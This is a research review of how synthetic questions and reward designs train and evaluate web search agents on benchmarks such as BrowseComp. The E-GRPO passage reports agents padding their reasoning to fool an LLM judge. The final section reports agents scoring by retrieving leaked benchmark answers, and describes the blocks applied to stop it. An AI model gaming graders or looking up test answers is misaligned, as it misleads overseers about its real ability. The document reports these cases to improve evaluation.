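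Another experiment avoids some of this problem by comparing versions of FORT with one another. Deng and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen3.5-4B on trajectories from each version. The model scored 61.9% on BrowseComp when trained on data made with all six controls, 58.1% without cycles, rare entities and derived facts, and 54.9% without any of the controls.

All three sets came from the same pipeline, but the weaker versions also produce shorter searches, so this experiment can't separate the value of a later answer from the value of a longer trajectory. The equal-length comparison does separate them, but its datasets differ in many other ways. Together, the two experiments make a better case for FORT than either alone, though a test that varied only the shortcuts would be stronger.

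All of these training results come from SFT, where the checking that follows an early answer may still be useful for a student to imitate. Shortcuts might do more harm in RL, because it rewards a shortcut as much as the intended search. Deng and colleagues leave RL to future work.

They also designed the generator, the measures and the comparisons themselves. The benchmark scores are a more independent check than the search measurements, but they depend on more than the training questions. The first version's agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, scored 72.2% on BrowseComp, ahead of 67.9% for MiroThinker-1.7-mini. The agent could clear its history and restart if it reached 300 turns without an answer. Without restarts, it scored 55.9%.

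### Removing redundant paths in EvoBrowseComp

FORT finds many shortcuts from an agent's searches, while *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for them in the structure of the question. EvoBrowseComp is a benchmark of 400 English and 400 Chinese questions, not a training set, but shortcuts are a problem for its question generator too.

After each draft, a language model converts the question into a graph. The nodes are sets of entities or attributes. The edges follow relations or intersect sets, as WebShaper's formulas do. They can also take a set's complement, which is everything outside it.

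Ordinary graph software then checks the graph for two faults. The first is a part with no connection to the rest, which means the question contains a fact the solver does not need. The instructions tell the model to follow the question's literal wording and not to invent a connection for such background facts. The second fault is a bypass, a path to the answer that skips some of the intended steps.

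Suppose a question leads from a prize to its winner, then to the winner's village, and asks for the village's only museum. If the question also says that the museum holds a certain ship's bell, an agent can go straight from the bell to the museum. The program would report this path, and a model would instruct the question writer to avoid it in the next draft. The process continues for at least five rounds, until the graph has at least five edges and neither fault remains.

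This check requires no searching, but it can find only the paths that the graph contains. If a page on the museum's website describes both the prizewinner and the village, that page covers the whole chain even though the graph has no bypass. This is less likely because each question draws on an average of 4.2 websites, but that figure counts only the sites the generator used, and a single other site may have all the facts.

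To keep models from answering from memory, Wang and colleagues require the final answer to depend on information that became available in 2026. A model also filters out older facts that it rates as too well known. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 46.2% of the English questions and 38.3% of the Chinese ones with tools, but only 9.0% and 14.0% without them. New facts will eventually enter training data, so Wang and colleagues plan to replace contaminated questions every year. The first set took about 40,000 GPU hours to build, or 50 per finished question.

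Two reviewers from the team checked 400 questions against their evidence, and 87.8% passed every test. To detect questions with a second valid answer, the program has six models attempt each question three times, and drops the question if more than 80% of the 18 attempts give the same answer and it differs from the expected one. A question with two valid answers could easily pass this check, since half the attempts might find each one.

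The English questions average 8.62 nodes, compared with 8.85 for BrowseComp's questions when Wang and colleagues convert them in the same way. The Alibaba model Qwen3.5-397B scored 42.0% on EvoBrowseComp and 69.0% on BrowseComp. This gap may overstate how much difficulty can differ between sets of questions with similar-sized graphs, because the BrowseComp score came from the model's developers, while Wang and colleagues allowed only 40 tool calls per question. That limit greatly affects some models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded it on 75.5% of the English questions at its highest reasoning setting and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%.

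Wang and colleagues did not compare questions made with and without the graph check, so the scores cannot show how much difficulty came from removing bypasses and how much from using recent facts.

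## What agents learn from these questions

Two agents can reach the same benchmark score with very different search habits. On a long question, it helps to persist after failed searches, reword queries, drop candidates that fit poorly, cross-check an answer and stop once there is enough evidence. Researchers have measured persistence most often, because it only requires counting tool calls, and there is less evidence for the other habits.

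### WebSailor's results from 2025

Li and colleagues tested whether WebSailor needed SFT before RL by training one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with both stages and another with RL alone. The RL-only copy improved more during RL but still ended with much lower scores, and the gap was widest on BrowseComp.

The difference in tool calls may explain this. The first copy already made many calls per question after SFT, and it continued to do so throughout RL. The RL-only copy made steadily more calls as training went on, but still far fewer than the first. WebSailor therefore seems to have learned persistence mainly from the teachers' trajectories. The developers kept only trajectories with more than five calls, so the student had no short searches to imitate.

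Li and colleagues call SFT indispensable for questions this hard. But RL lasted only 50 steps, and the copy trained with RL alone might have narrowed the gap further with more training.

RL mainly made WebSailor more consistent. Li and colleagues compared pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, with pass@3, the share of questions solved in at least one of three attempts. Before RL, pass@3 was much higher than pass@1 on BrowseComp, so the agent could solve many questions only some of the time. RL raised both, but proportionally it raised pass@1 much more. Li and colleagues conclude that RL reinforces strategies that already work occasionally. Some of the difference is arithmetic, though. If the pass rate on a question rises from 40% to 70%, the chance of at least one success in three attempts rises only from 78% to 97%.

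Training on hard questions did not make the agent worse at easy ones. On 200 random questions from SimpleQA, WebSailor scored higher than every other agent and model in the comparison. It sometimes made several tool calls on questions that looked simple. Li and colleagues read some of these trajectories and found that the agent was often checking its first finding against other sources. They give no figure for this, so it is unclear how much of the extra searching was useful. Long searches were also a problem, since many of WebSailor's failures came from running out of context.

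### Longer searches and better ones

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) found that the amount of searching was only weakly related to the quality of the answers. They ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same retriever and evaluation setup, then checked their findings on BrowseComp with a live search service. Harder questions tend to cause both longer searches and more failures, so this result does not prove that extra searches are useless.

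Their other findings help explain the weak relationship. The agents often found useful evidence early, but they kept searching and found little more. Deng and colleagues saw the same pattern with OpenSeeker's questions.

Liu and Zhu also distinguish between exploratory and redundant rewording. Suppose a search for "blind composer who trained as a lawyer" finds nothing. A search for "organist, former magistrate, lost his sight" describes the person in different terms, while "lawyer who became a blind composer" will probably return the same pages. Exploratory rewording remained useful in their tests, but the best agents issued far fewer redundant queries. The agents differed in many ways, so the comparison does not show that removing redundant queries would improve a weaker agent.

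Developers can influence these habits by choosing which trajectories the student imitates. *SearchArt* dropped trajectories that had fewer than 3 or more than 100 turns, failures in over 20% of tool calls, or repetitive reasoning. Its 3-turn minimum lets in many searches that WebSailor's filter would have excluded. SFT can also shorten searches when the student initially searches too much and the trajectories are direct, as happened with GRADS questions.

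### Partial credit for finding the right entities

Ordinary RL for search agents rewards only the final answer. Suppose a question asks who directed the 1997 film starring the actor who won an Oscar for *The Revenant*. An agent that identifies Leonardo DiCaprio and *Titanic* but names the wrong director gets the same reward as one that finds neither. But the question generator has a record of the entities it used to build the question, and a training program can use that record to distinguish the two failures.

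Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, do this with a method called E-GRPO. For each rollout i, they calculate the share of the question's entities that appear in the agent's thoughts,

γᵢ = entities named ÷ all entities in the record

and divide it by the highest share that any rollout in the group achieved. The result, γ̂ᵢ, runs from 0 to 1. The reward is then

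- 1 if the answer is correct
- α · γ̂ᵢ if the answer is wrong
- 0 if the rollout breaks the required format or runs too long

with α normally set to 0.3. The table applies this to four invented attempts at the *Titanic* question, using the GRPO formula to turn rewards into advantages.

| Entities named | Answer | Advantage, answer only | Reward with partial credit | Advantage with partial credit |
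|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Right | 1.73 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Both | Wrong | −0.58 | 0.30 | −0.16 |
| One | Wrong | −0.58 | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Neither | Wrong | −0.58 | 0 | −0.95 |

Training still discourages all three failures, but it discourages the near miss much less.

If all four attempts fail, ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing. Suppose instead that failed attempts earn partial credit for the entities they name, and that one names both entities, one names a single entity and two name neither. Their advantages are about 1.5, 0.3, −0.9 and −0.9, so training encourages the best failure almost as strongly as it would a success. The value of α makes no difference here, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Partial credit therefore lets the model learn from questions it cannot yet solve, but broken questions now affect training too.

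Before using this reward, Zhao and colleagues checked whether naming the entities correlates with answering correctly. They had WebSailor's seven-billion-parameter agent attempt SailorFog-QA questions eight times each. Correct attempts named more of the entities than wrong attempts did on 1,939 questions, and fewer on 487.

They count only entities in the agent's thoughts, because a name can appear in a search result without the agent noticing it. They also require an exact match, because when they tried a language model as the judge, the agent learned to pad its thoughts with relevant-sounding phrases that the judge wrongly credited. Exact matching is stricter than necessary, since an agent that writes "RGS Founder's Medal" gets no credit for the recorded entity "Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal". Allowing five to ten variants of each name raised scores by at most 0.7 points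 on four benchmarks.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two rewards on the same 1,000 questions, starting from the same SFT models. For a seven-billion-parameter model, BrowseComp accuracy was 5.7% after SFT, 6.3% after ordinary GRPO and 9.3% after GRPO with partial credit. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 10.8%, 12.3% and 12.9%, so partial credit added only 0.6 points over ordinary GRPO, compared with 3 points for the smaller model.

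With a partial-credit weight of α = 0.1, the smaller model scored 7.2% on BrowseComp. With α = 0.5, it scored 6.3%, no better than with ordinary GRPO. Zhao and colleagues suggest that too large a bonus makes training focus less on getting the answer right.

With partial credit, the 30-billion-parameter model made slightly fewer tool calls during training. Partial credit also raised the smaller model's pass@3 on GAIA from 44.7% to 51.5%, while ordinary GRPO left it unchanged. This suggests that partial credit helped the smaller model solve questions it had not been solving before, rather than only making it more consistent.

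One example involves cross-checking. The question describes a naval officer who led a polar expedition, proposed an international scientific initiative and won a British medal. Karl Weyprecht and Julius von Payer led the expedition together. The agent trained with ordinary GRPO found Payer on a list of medal winners and gave his name, but Weyprecht had proposed the initiative, the International Polar Year. The agent trained with partial credit connected the proposal to Weyprecht and answered correctly. A single pair of attempts cannot establish that the agents generally differ in how they check answers or drop weak candidates, and neither habit is as simple to measure as the number of calls.

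Other failures remained. In one, an agent searched for a multi-screen instrument and forgot that the answer had to be a year. In another, it sent three similar queries at once and missed the useful result in the text they returned.

### Credit by distance from the answer

E-GRPO gives every recorded entity equal value and assigns one reward to the whole attempt. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, instead score individual steps by how close they come to the answer. Their method, SAPO, needs a graph of the entities behind each question. If d(v) is the number of links between entity v and the answer, the entity is worth

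c(v) = 2^(−d(v))

The score of step t, rₜ, is the sum of c(v) over the entities that first appear in search results at that step and those that the agent first mentions in a thought at that step after seeing them in earlier results. An entity can earn credit once when the agent retrieves it and again when the agent uses it.

One of their questions asks for a roofing material developed in the year a South American football team was founded. The question describes the team through the initials of a former player and the current captain. The answer is asphalt shingle, the year is 1893, the team is Argentina and the captain is Lionel Messi. In the graph, 1893 is one link from the answer, Argentina is two and Messi is three, so they are worth 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

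However, distance from the answer is not always a good measure of progress. The same graph links asphalt shingle directly to "waterproofing and decoration", a phrase taken from the question. Under the formula, retrieving that phrase scores as high as finding the year.

SAPO compares each step's score with the average for the attempt, divides by the standard deviation and limits the result to between −1 and 1. If this adjusted score is sₜ and A is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, the advantage for the step is

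Aₜ = A + λ |A| sₜ

with λ = 0.5. For a correct attempt with A = 1.7, the steps get between 0.85 and 2.55. For a wrong one with A = −0.6, they get between −0.9 and −0.3. A good step in a failed attempt therefore receives less blame but never positive encouragement. If A is zero because every attempt had the same result, the step scores have no effect, so SAPO does not share E-GRPO's ability to learn from groups in which every attempt fails.

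To justify the measure, Liu and colleagues tracked the distance between the answer and the closest entity each attempt had reached so far. After one step, the average distance was 1.8 links for attempts that eventually succeeded and 2.8 for those that failed. After eight steps, the averages were 0.1 and 3.4. Some of this gap is inevitable, since an agent usually has to find the answer to give it. The average for failed attempts also rises at some steps. This distance can't increase within one attempt, so the averages must cover different attempts at different steps.

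With an eight-billion-parameter model, SAPO scored 4.9% on BrowseComp, compared with 4.3% for GRPO on the same questions, a difference of about eight questions. Removing the credit for retrieving entities lowered SAPO's score to 3.5%, and removing the credit for mentioning them lowered it to 3.4%, both below GRPO. SAPO also scored below GRPO when λ was 0.3 (3.5%) or 1 (2.9%), and when the 2 in the formula for c(v) was replaced by 1 (2.3%) or 4 (3.5%). Only the chosen combination beat GRPO on this benchmark, and each figure comes from a single run.

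For the 30-billion-parameter model, the gap was far larger at a context limit of 128,000 tokens, with 42.8% for SAPO and 14.9% for GRPO, but it was much smaller at shorter limits.

| Context limit (tokens) | GRPO on BrowseComp | SAPO on BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 23.9% | 30.5% |
| 32,000 | 27.9% | 35.9% |
| 64,000 | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| 128,000 | 14.9% | 42.8% |

At 64,000 tokens, the limit used in training, SAPO led by only 3.1 points. Most of its lead at 128,000 tokens comes from a collapse in the GRPO agent's score. The score of a MiroThinker agent, which was not part of the comparison between GRPO and SAPO, also collapsed, from 39.1% to 0.7%. SAPO may help an agent cope with long searches, or something about the longest setting may have affected some agents more than others.

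### PrimeSeeker's separate skills

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSeeker*, argue that developers should decide which search skills a question teaches instead of relying on its length or the size of its graph. They break a search into two operations. The agent first identifies something from a description, then uses its name to look up something else. They write this as

C(a) ⇒ a → z

where C(a) is a set of clues about a hidden entity a, and z is what the agent finds by following a relation from a. That may be the answer, another named entity or a new set of clues.

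One of their questions mentions a seventeenth-century play in which a character forces two others into a temporary marriage ceremony, then asks on which island someone recorded such a ceremony in the late 1600s. The agent has to identify the play as *The Witch*. It can then learn that the ceremony was a handfasting, connect handfasting to Scotland and find the record from the Isle of Skye. Each hidden entity has two or three clues from different web pages, and a model checks that the clues together fit only that entity.

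The generator also lists the facts that a successful search should establish, four of them for the Skye question. A program first uses this list to help the teacher. Whenever a search result contains one of the facts, the program highlights the relevant sentences, except those that directly reveal the answer. It removes the highlights before SFT, so the student sees only the original text.

On the same questions, relevant highlights raised the teachers' accuracy by 2 to 7 points, while random highlights lowered it by 23 to 35 points. The effect on search length depended on the teacher. Qwen3, which made about seven calls without highlights, made two or three more with relevant ones, while DeepSeek-V4 went from about 25 calls to 22 in one test and from 29 to 25 in the other. Better attention to evidence apparently kept Qwen3 from stopping too early and let DeepSeek-V4 finish sooner.

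The finished trajectories averaged 19.5 tool calls, compared with 47.0 for OpenSeeker's and 65.1 for REDSearcher's. Only 0.1% of the searches in these finished trajectories exactly repeated an earlier query, but OpenSeeker's rate was also low, at 1.6%. Counting exact repeats probably misses most of the redundant rewording that Liu and Zhu describe.

In RL, the list of facts provides partial credit. A separate model checks which facts the agent has established from what it retrieved. The reward is

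R = R_out + min(0.1 · n_chain + 0.2 · correct · n_answer, 0.5)

where R_out is the reward for the final answer, n_chain is the number of intermediate facts established, n_answer is the number that directly support the answer, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. On the Skye question, an agent that establishes all three intermediate facts but names the wrong island gets 0.3.

Peng and colleagues ran RL with and without this partial credit, using the same questions and the same 30-billion-parameter SFT model. The scores are averages over three runs, and both BrowseComp tests used 200 questions.

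| Benchmark | After SFT | RL, answer only | RL with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 34.3% | 32.8% | 39.2% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 40.8% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| DeepSearch-2505 | 71.6% | 74.0% | 76.0% |
| DeepSearch-2510 | 40.3% | 35.8% | 41.0% |
| GAIA | 58.3% | 56.3% | 62.1% |

Partial credit scored higher than answer-only RL on four of the five benchmarks but 5.2 points lower on BrowseComp-ZH. Part of its advantage comes from answer-only RL having lowered three of the five scores. The benchmarks test whole searches, so they do not show whether the agent improved at identifying hidden entities, following relations or both.

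Peng and colleagues also emphasize efficiency. With up to 300 tool calls per question and several retries, PrimeSeeker solved 91 of 100 DeepSearch-2505 questions using an average of 21.8 calls, while MiroThinker solved 85 using 99.9. But the test ended as soon as an answer matched the reference, so the agents did not have to judge when to stop. On single attempts at the newer DeepSearch-2510 questions, MiroThinker's reported score was 57.2%, well above PrimeSeeker's 41.0%.

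### When the agent takes another route

A generator records one way to reach the answer, but there may be others. An agent could find the Isle of Skye through a history of Scottish marriage customs without identifying the play. The three rewards score such an attempt differently.

E-GRPO gives every correct answer a reward of 1, regardless of which entities the agent named. An agent that takes a new route is at a disadvantage only when its answer is wrong, because E-GRPO gives no partial credit for useful steps on that route.

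SAPO still encourages a correct attempt that takes another route, but it spreads the advantage less evenly across the steps. Suppose the attempt has ten steps and finds nothing from the graph until it reaches the answer at the last step. By the formula, each of the first nine steps gets about 83% of the usual advantage, and the last gets 150%.

PrimeSeeker's reward can discourage the new route. If R_out is 1 for a correct answer, an agent that establishes all four facts about Skye gets 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, while an agent that establishes only the last one gets 1.2. In a group with three attempts that establish all four facts and one that establishes only the last, the latter has an advantage of about −1.7, even though its answer is right. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not cover every valid path.

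Discouraging another route may be desirable if it is a shortcut, but none of these rewards can distinguish a shortcut from an equally thorough search through different sources.

An incomplete graph can also erase the benefit of partial credit, because the agent earns nothing for finding a useful entity that the graph lacks. The same problem arises when the agent takes an unforeseen route. When Liu and colleagues randomly deleted 10% of the entities in SAPO's graphs, the score on BrowseComp-ZH fell from 22.2% to 19.4%, slightly below GRPO's 19.7%. With 30% deleted, it fell to 17.9%.

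### Questions, trajectories and base models

A new agent may score higher than an old one because of its training questions, the teacher's trajectories, a better base model, or a larger search budget. Most projects change several of these at once. The three RL comparisons keep the questions, SFT trajectories and base model the same, so they isolate the effect of the reward, though SAPO's result also depends heavily on the context limit.

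The JD.com experiment on familiar entities is the clearest evidence that the questions have an effect, because Liu and colleagues kept the teacher, the student and the number of trajectories the same. But questions affect SFT only through the trajectories a teacher produces for them, so some of the 6-to-8-point gain may come from longer searches. FORT avoids that problem by comparing question sets at equal search length, but its sets differ in more ways.

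RL without new teacher trajectories is a more direct test. DeepDive used this test to compare walk questions with HotpotQA, but found a small difference.

Researchers can also keep the questions and change the trajectories. *LongSeeker* (2026) reuses 10,000 of OpenSeeker's questions, but its teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, also decides at each step how to manage the context, and the student learns those decisions along with the searches. If its agent does better than OpenSeeker's, new questions cannot be the reason, but it would be unclear whether the new trajectories or the context management helped, because both changed.

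PrimeSeeker's test isolates the effect of highlights by keeping the questions and teachers the same, but it measures only the teachers' accuracy. Peng and colleagues did not train a second student on trajectories made without highlights. Some of the skill of OpenSeeker's student may likewise come from the summaries that Du and colleagues gave its teacher, rather than from the questions.

The base model can matter far more than any of these choices. On the 130 BrowseComp questions in the JD.com study, one student model scored about 2.5% before training and a newer one scored 44.1%. That difference is about five times the largest gain from choosing better entities. A newer model may search better, but it may also have memorized more. In tests that The Decoder describes, Kimi-K2.6 answered 25.5% of BrowseComp's questions without tools and 2.3% when it could search but the supporting documents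 were missing. As searches went on, 70 to 80% of the queries came from the models' own ideas.

The search environment also affects scores. SAPO's developers reran several older agents without retraining them, using a search tool that returned passages of up to 300 characters and could not open full pages. WebExplorer's agent scored 2.9% on BrowseComp, compared with 15.7% in its own report, and the 32-billion-parameter WebSailor agent scored 5.5% instead of 10.5%.

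## Transfer to other questions and document collections

Agents trained on synthetic questions may face three important changes besides a new search tool. They may have to search the live web after training on a closed collection of documents, answer questions about recent events after training on facts that have been public for years, or gather and reconcile many sources after training on questions with one short answer. Agents have coped best with the move to the live web.

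### An invented world

*SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one pass of live-web RL through 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and three searches per rollout, takes 720,000 searches and costs over $500. Searching a stored copy of Wikipedia avoids those fees, but the training questions often come from another source and may not match the copy's contents.

When the reference answer disagrees with the stored pages, training can reward a wrong answer as well as deny credit to a right one. Suppose a question asks who manages a football club, and the reference answer names the old manager while the stored page names the new one. Three of four rollouts read the page and give the new name, while the fourth skips the search and recalls the old one. Only the fourth earns a reward, so GRPO gives it an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58, which trains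 the model to answer from memory instead of searching.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by inventing both the facts and the documents, so no model can have memorized the answers. A program creates about 3,600 fictional people, cities, organizations and other entities under fixed rules, such as one country per city. A language model then writes a Wikipedia-style page for each entity from its attributes and links. The questions come from the same graph as the pages, so the two should agree unless the model miscopies a fact.

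The program also checks that an agent can find each link by searching. It writes 15 queries for each link and keeps the link only if at least five return the linked entity's page.

The graph yields about 41,000 questions with one to 12 hops. Roughly three quarters are simple chains. Others join two separate chains, for example by asking which of two people is older, or use the answer to one chain as the start of another. The agent trains with GRPO in two stages, first on chains of up to six hops, then on the more complex questions and longer chains.

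Zhang and colleagues tested the result with real search on GAIA and on xbench-DeepSearch, a set of 100 harder search questions. The table shows the share of questions each agent solved in at least one of four attempts. Every agent started from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| ASearcher, stored documents | 26.2% | 43.0% |
| ASearcher, live web | 38.8% | 32.0% |
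| SearchGym, both stages | 42.7% | 49.0% |
| SearchGym, first stage only | 28.2% | 37.0% |
| SearchGym, all questions mixed together | 34.0% | 48.0% |

An agent trained only on invented pages thus did better on the real web than one trained there. It led by four of the 103 questions on GAIA and 17 of the 100 on xbench-DeepSearch. ASearcher also trained on different questions, so its lower scores may have little to do with training on the live web. Its two versions rank in opposite orders on the two benchmarks, which suggests that single scores of this kind are unstable.

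The complex questions clearly helped, since without the second stage the agent answered 15 fewer questions correctly on GAIA and 12 fewer on xbench-DeepSearch. The evidence that the order of training helped is mixed. When all the questions were presented together, the agent answered nine fewer correctly on GAIA but only one fewer on xbench-DeepSearch.

Zhang and colleagues also blame mismatched data for a Search-R1 training run in which the reward collapsed after about 160 steps. They took the reward curve from public logs and did not repeat the run with corrected data. In their own comparison, Search-R1 averaged 52.6% on seven simpler benchmarks when trained with PPO and 39.7% with GRPO, so the choice of algorithm may explain part of the collapse.

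Transfer was weaker in the other direction. The web-trained ASearcher agent answered 24.5% of SearchGym's simple test questions and 7.2% of its complex ones, compared with 71.6% and 41.1% for the SearchGym agent. The SearchGym agent had an advantage on this test because it had trained on questions of the same form in the same world.

### Stored copies of real pages

Invented pages are tidier than real ones. *LiteResearcher* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a stored collection of about 32 million real pages from more than a million sites. A model writes questions from Wikipedia and BBC News articles, and a program searches the live web for related pages to add to the collection. The program also deletes the article behind each question, so the agent has to find the answer elsewhere.

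Many of these questions are simple, such as how many stations a new tram line in Edmonton had when it opened. Others require the agent to combine several clues, compare sources or calculate a statistic.

The agent, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learned to use the tools through SFT on trajectories from Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger open agent from Alibaba. All of its RL took place on the stored pages. It made 73.2 million tool calls, for which commercial services would have charged an estimated $59,000 to $243,000. Qu and colleagues put their cost at zero, excluding hardware.

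On the live web, the agent scored 55.6% on GAIA after SFT and 71.3% after RL, slightly above its teacher's 70.9%. RL also raised its scores on the seven other benchmarks. During RL, the agent gradually opened more pages, sent more queries at once and took more reasoning steps, and these increases appeared on GAIA at the same time as on the training questions. The matching increases are more direct evidence of transfer than a comparison with another project's agent.

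On BrowseComp, the agent scored 20.3% with its full context window and 27.5% when a second model summarized its earlier steps. Qu and colleagues attribute the low scores to small models' trouble with long contexts, but the training questions may also have given the agent too little practice with very long searches.

One of the agent's successful attempts, which took 140 steps, shows both the skill and its limits. The question asked for an author and gave six biographical clues, including a childhood nightmare about a wolf. The agent identified the nightmare as the most distinctive clue in its first thought, but spent more than 100 steps checking candidates it found through the less distinctive clues. It then searched for the nightmare, found an interview that mentioned it, and confirmed the other five clues from separate pages.

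*DeepSearch-World* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses a closed environment, in which the same search always returns the same results. Its 420,000 questions were built from random walks, and its training uses neither RL nor a stronger teacher. The model attempts the questions, a program filters the attempts, and the model is then fine-tuned on those that pass, after which the cycle repeats with the improved model. The resulting nine-billion-parameter agent scored 93.4% on HotpotQA, 61.5% on GAIA and 31.2% on BrowseComp. These scores show that a model can reach a competitive level without imitating a better one, but they don't separate the effect of training from the model's initial ability.

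*SSRL* (2025) uses no documents in training. During RL, the model answers its own queries from memory, and the skill reportedly carries over to real search engines. This can teach an agent to break a question into queries, but it can hardly teach the agent to find something the model doesn't know.

Transfer from a closed collection is not always this strong, as the much smaller gains on the live web in *TRACE* showed.

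### Questions with a recent clue

A model gets the same credit on BrowseComp for finding an answer as for confirming one it remembers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose no-tools test The Decoder reported, built *LiveBrowseComp* to try to separate the two. People wrote its 335 questions starting from databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. Each question has at least one clue from the 90 days before the benchmark's construction. A filter removed events whose details could still change, as well as widely reported events, which a model might learn about soon after they happen.

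Separate reviewers then tested whether other answers suggested by language models also fit each question, and searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones. Three more people tried to solve the question, and Fan and colleagues dropped it if any of them succeeded within 30 minutes.

Only a clue has to be recent, so the answer can be old. One question begins with a software vulnerability disclosed in 2026. It then asks for the year of an older vulnerability of the same type, in an email marketing tool, that attackers could exploit through two PHP files with very similar names. The answer is 2020. An agent might find the older vulnerability by searching for the tool and the two files, without identifying the recent one. The check for older replacement pages might not catch this shortcut, because the agent can skip the recent page without finding a replacement for it.

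The recent clues do keep models from answering from memory. Without tools, every model that Fan and colleagues tested scored below 2%. EvoBrowseComp's facts from 2026 were less effective at preventing answers from memory.

With tools, the eleven models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp and between 28.0% and 43.2% on LiveBrowseComp. Fan and colleagues describe the drops as 25 to 40 points, but the drops in their individual results range from 13.8 to 35.8. People found the two benchmarks about equally hard, solving 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models scored lower on LiveBrowseComp because memory no longer helped them.

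If that were the whole explanation, scores should drop further for models that have memorized more of BrowseComp. The table shows the six models for which Fan and colleagues give both results. The second column is the share of BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model answered without tools in at least one of four attempts. The next two columns are averages over four attempts with tools.

| Model | Without tools | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop (points) |
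|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

The relationship is weak, since GLM 5.1 answered about half as much from memory as MiniMax M2.5 but its score dropped slightly further. Memory can also help without supplying the whole answer, for instance by suggesting which candidates to check, and a test without tools would miss much of that. Another possible explanation is that these agents could only search, read pages and run code, while a person can use the filters on a sports or vulnerability database.

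The models that do best on BrowseComp, which tests older facts, are mostly also the best on LiveBrowseComp, which tests newer ones. Fan and colleagues also argue that BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance, but their rank correlation between the two benchmarks is still fairly high, at 0.74 across eleven models. Much of the reordering comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the correlation is about 0.9.

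### How much of a BrowseComp gain carries over

Measuring how much training on synthetic questions helps with new ones requires scores from the same model before and after training, rather than a comparison of finished models. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides these scores for Qwen3.5-9B.

Their generator starts from an uncommon target and collects clues that each fit many things but together fit only one. It adds distractors, which are true but even less specific, and replaces names in the clues with further descriptions. It then searches for rival answers, as *Marco DeepResearch* does, and applies a repair step like FORT's.

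The model was trained with SFT and then RL. The stage-by-stage comparison did not include LiveBrowseComp, so its middle cell is blank. Seal-0 is a benchmark with noisy or conflicting search results.

| Benchmark | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 18.3% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| LiveBrowseComp | 17.0% | – | 31.3% |
| GAIA | 60.2% | 63.1% | 75.7% |
| Seal-0 | 28.8% | 34.2% | 50.0% |

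The untrained model scored about the same on BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp. Training added 43.3 points on BrowseComp but only 14.3 on LiveBrowseComp, so the gain was about a third as large on questions with recent clues. The starting score on LiveBrowseComp comes from an earlier report and may reflect different settings, so this fraction is approximate.

Memory is an unlikely explanation for most of this gap. Pang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp without tools, but open models based on a larger Qwen3.5 model averaged 1.5%. The small agent presumably can answer few questions from memory either, yet its final scores on the two benchmarks differ by 30 points, about as much as those of models with far more stored knowledge. Its training questions may simply be more like BrowseComp's, with their uncommon targets and indirect clues, than like questions about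 a recent earthquake or software flaw.

The gains from the two training stages also transferred differently. SFT raised the BrowseComp score by 37 points but added only about three on GAIA and five on Seal-0. RL added six points on BrowseComp, 13 on GAIA and 16 on Seal-0. LiteResearcher's large gain on GAIA also came from RL. This pattern may not be general, since RL did little for DeepDive's smaller model. The RL method also mattered in *Glasseek*, where a standard version that did not summarize earlier steps when the context filled up lowered the BrowseComp score by 8.5 points.

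### Leaked benchmark answers

An agent searching the live web can also find the benchmark itself. Sites such as Hugging Face host copies of BrowseComp's questions and answers, and some pages contain records of earlier agents' attempts.

Pang and colleagues looked for this leakage in the trajectories of five other agents. A program flagged requests for benchmark pages, and a language model checked whether the returned text closely matched the question. They counted an attempt as leaked only if both checks were positive. They then blocked the known sources, filtered search queries and results that named a benchmark, and restricted access to local files.

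| Agent | Leaked attempts | Accuracy on those, before → after blocking | Overall accuracy, before → after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

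Leaks made almost no difference to the overall scores of three of the agents. They added 5.1 points to Agents-A1's score, enough to put it ahead of Pang and colleagues' own agent, which scored 61.6% with the safeguards on. The audit probably underestimates the effect of leaks, because it can miss copies on sites that no one has listed. Still, the gains it measured are much smaller than the drops in score on LiveBrowseComp.

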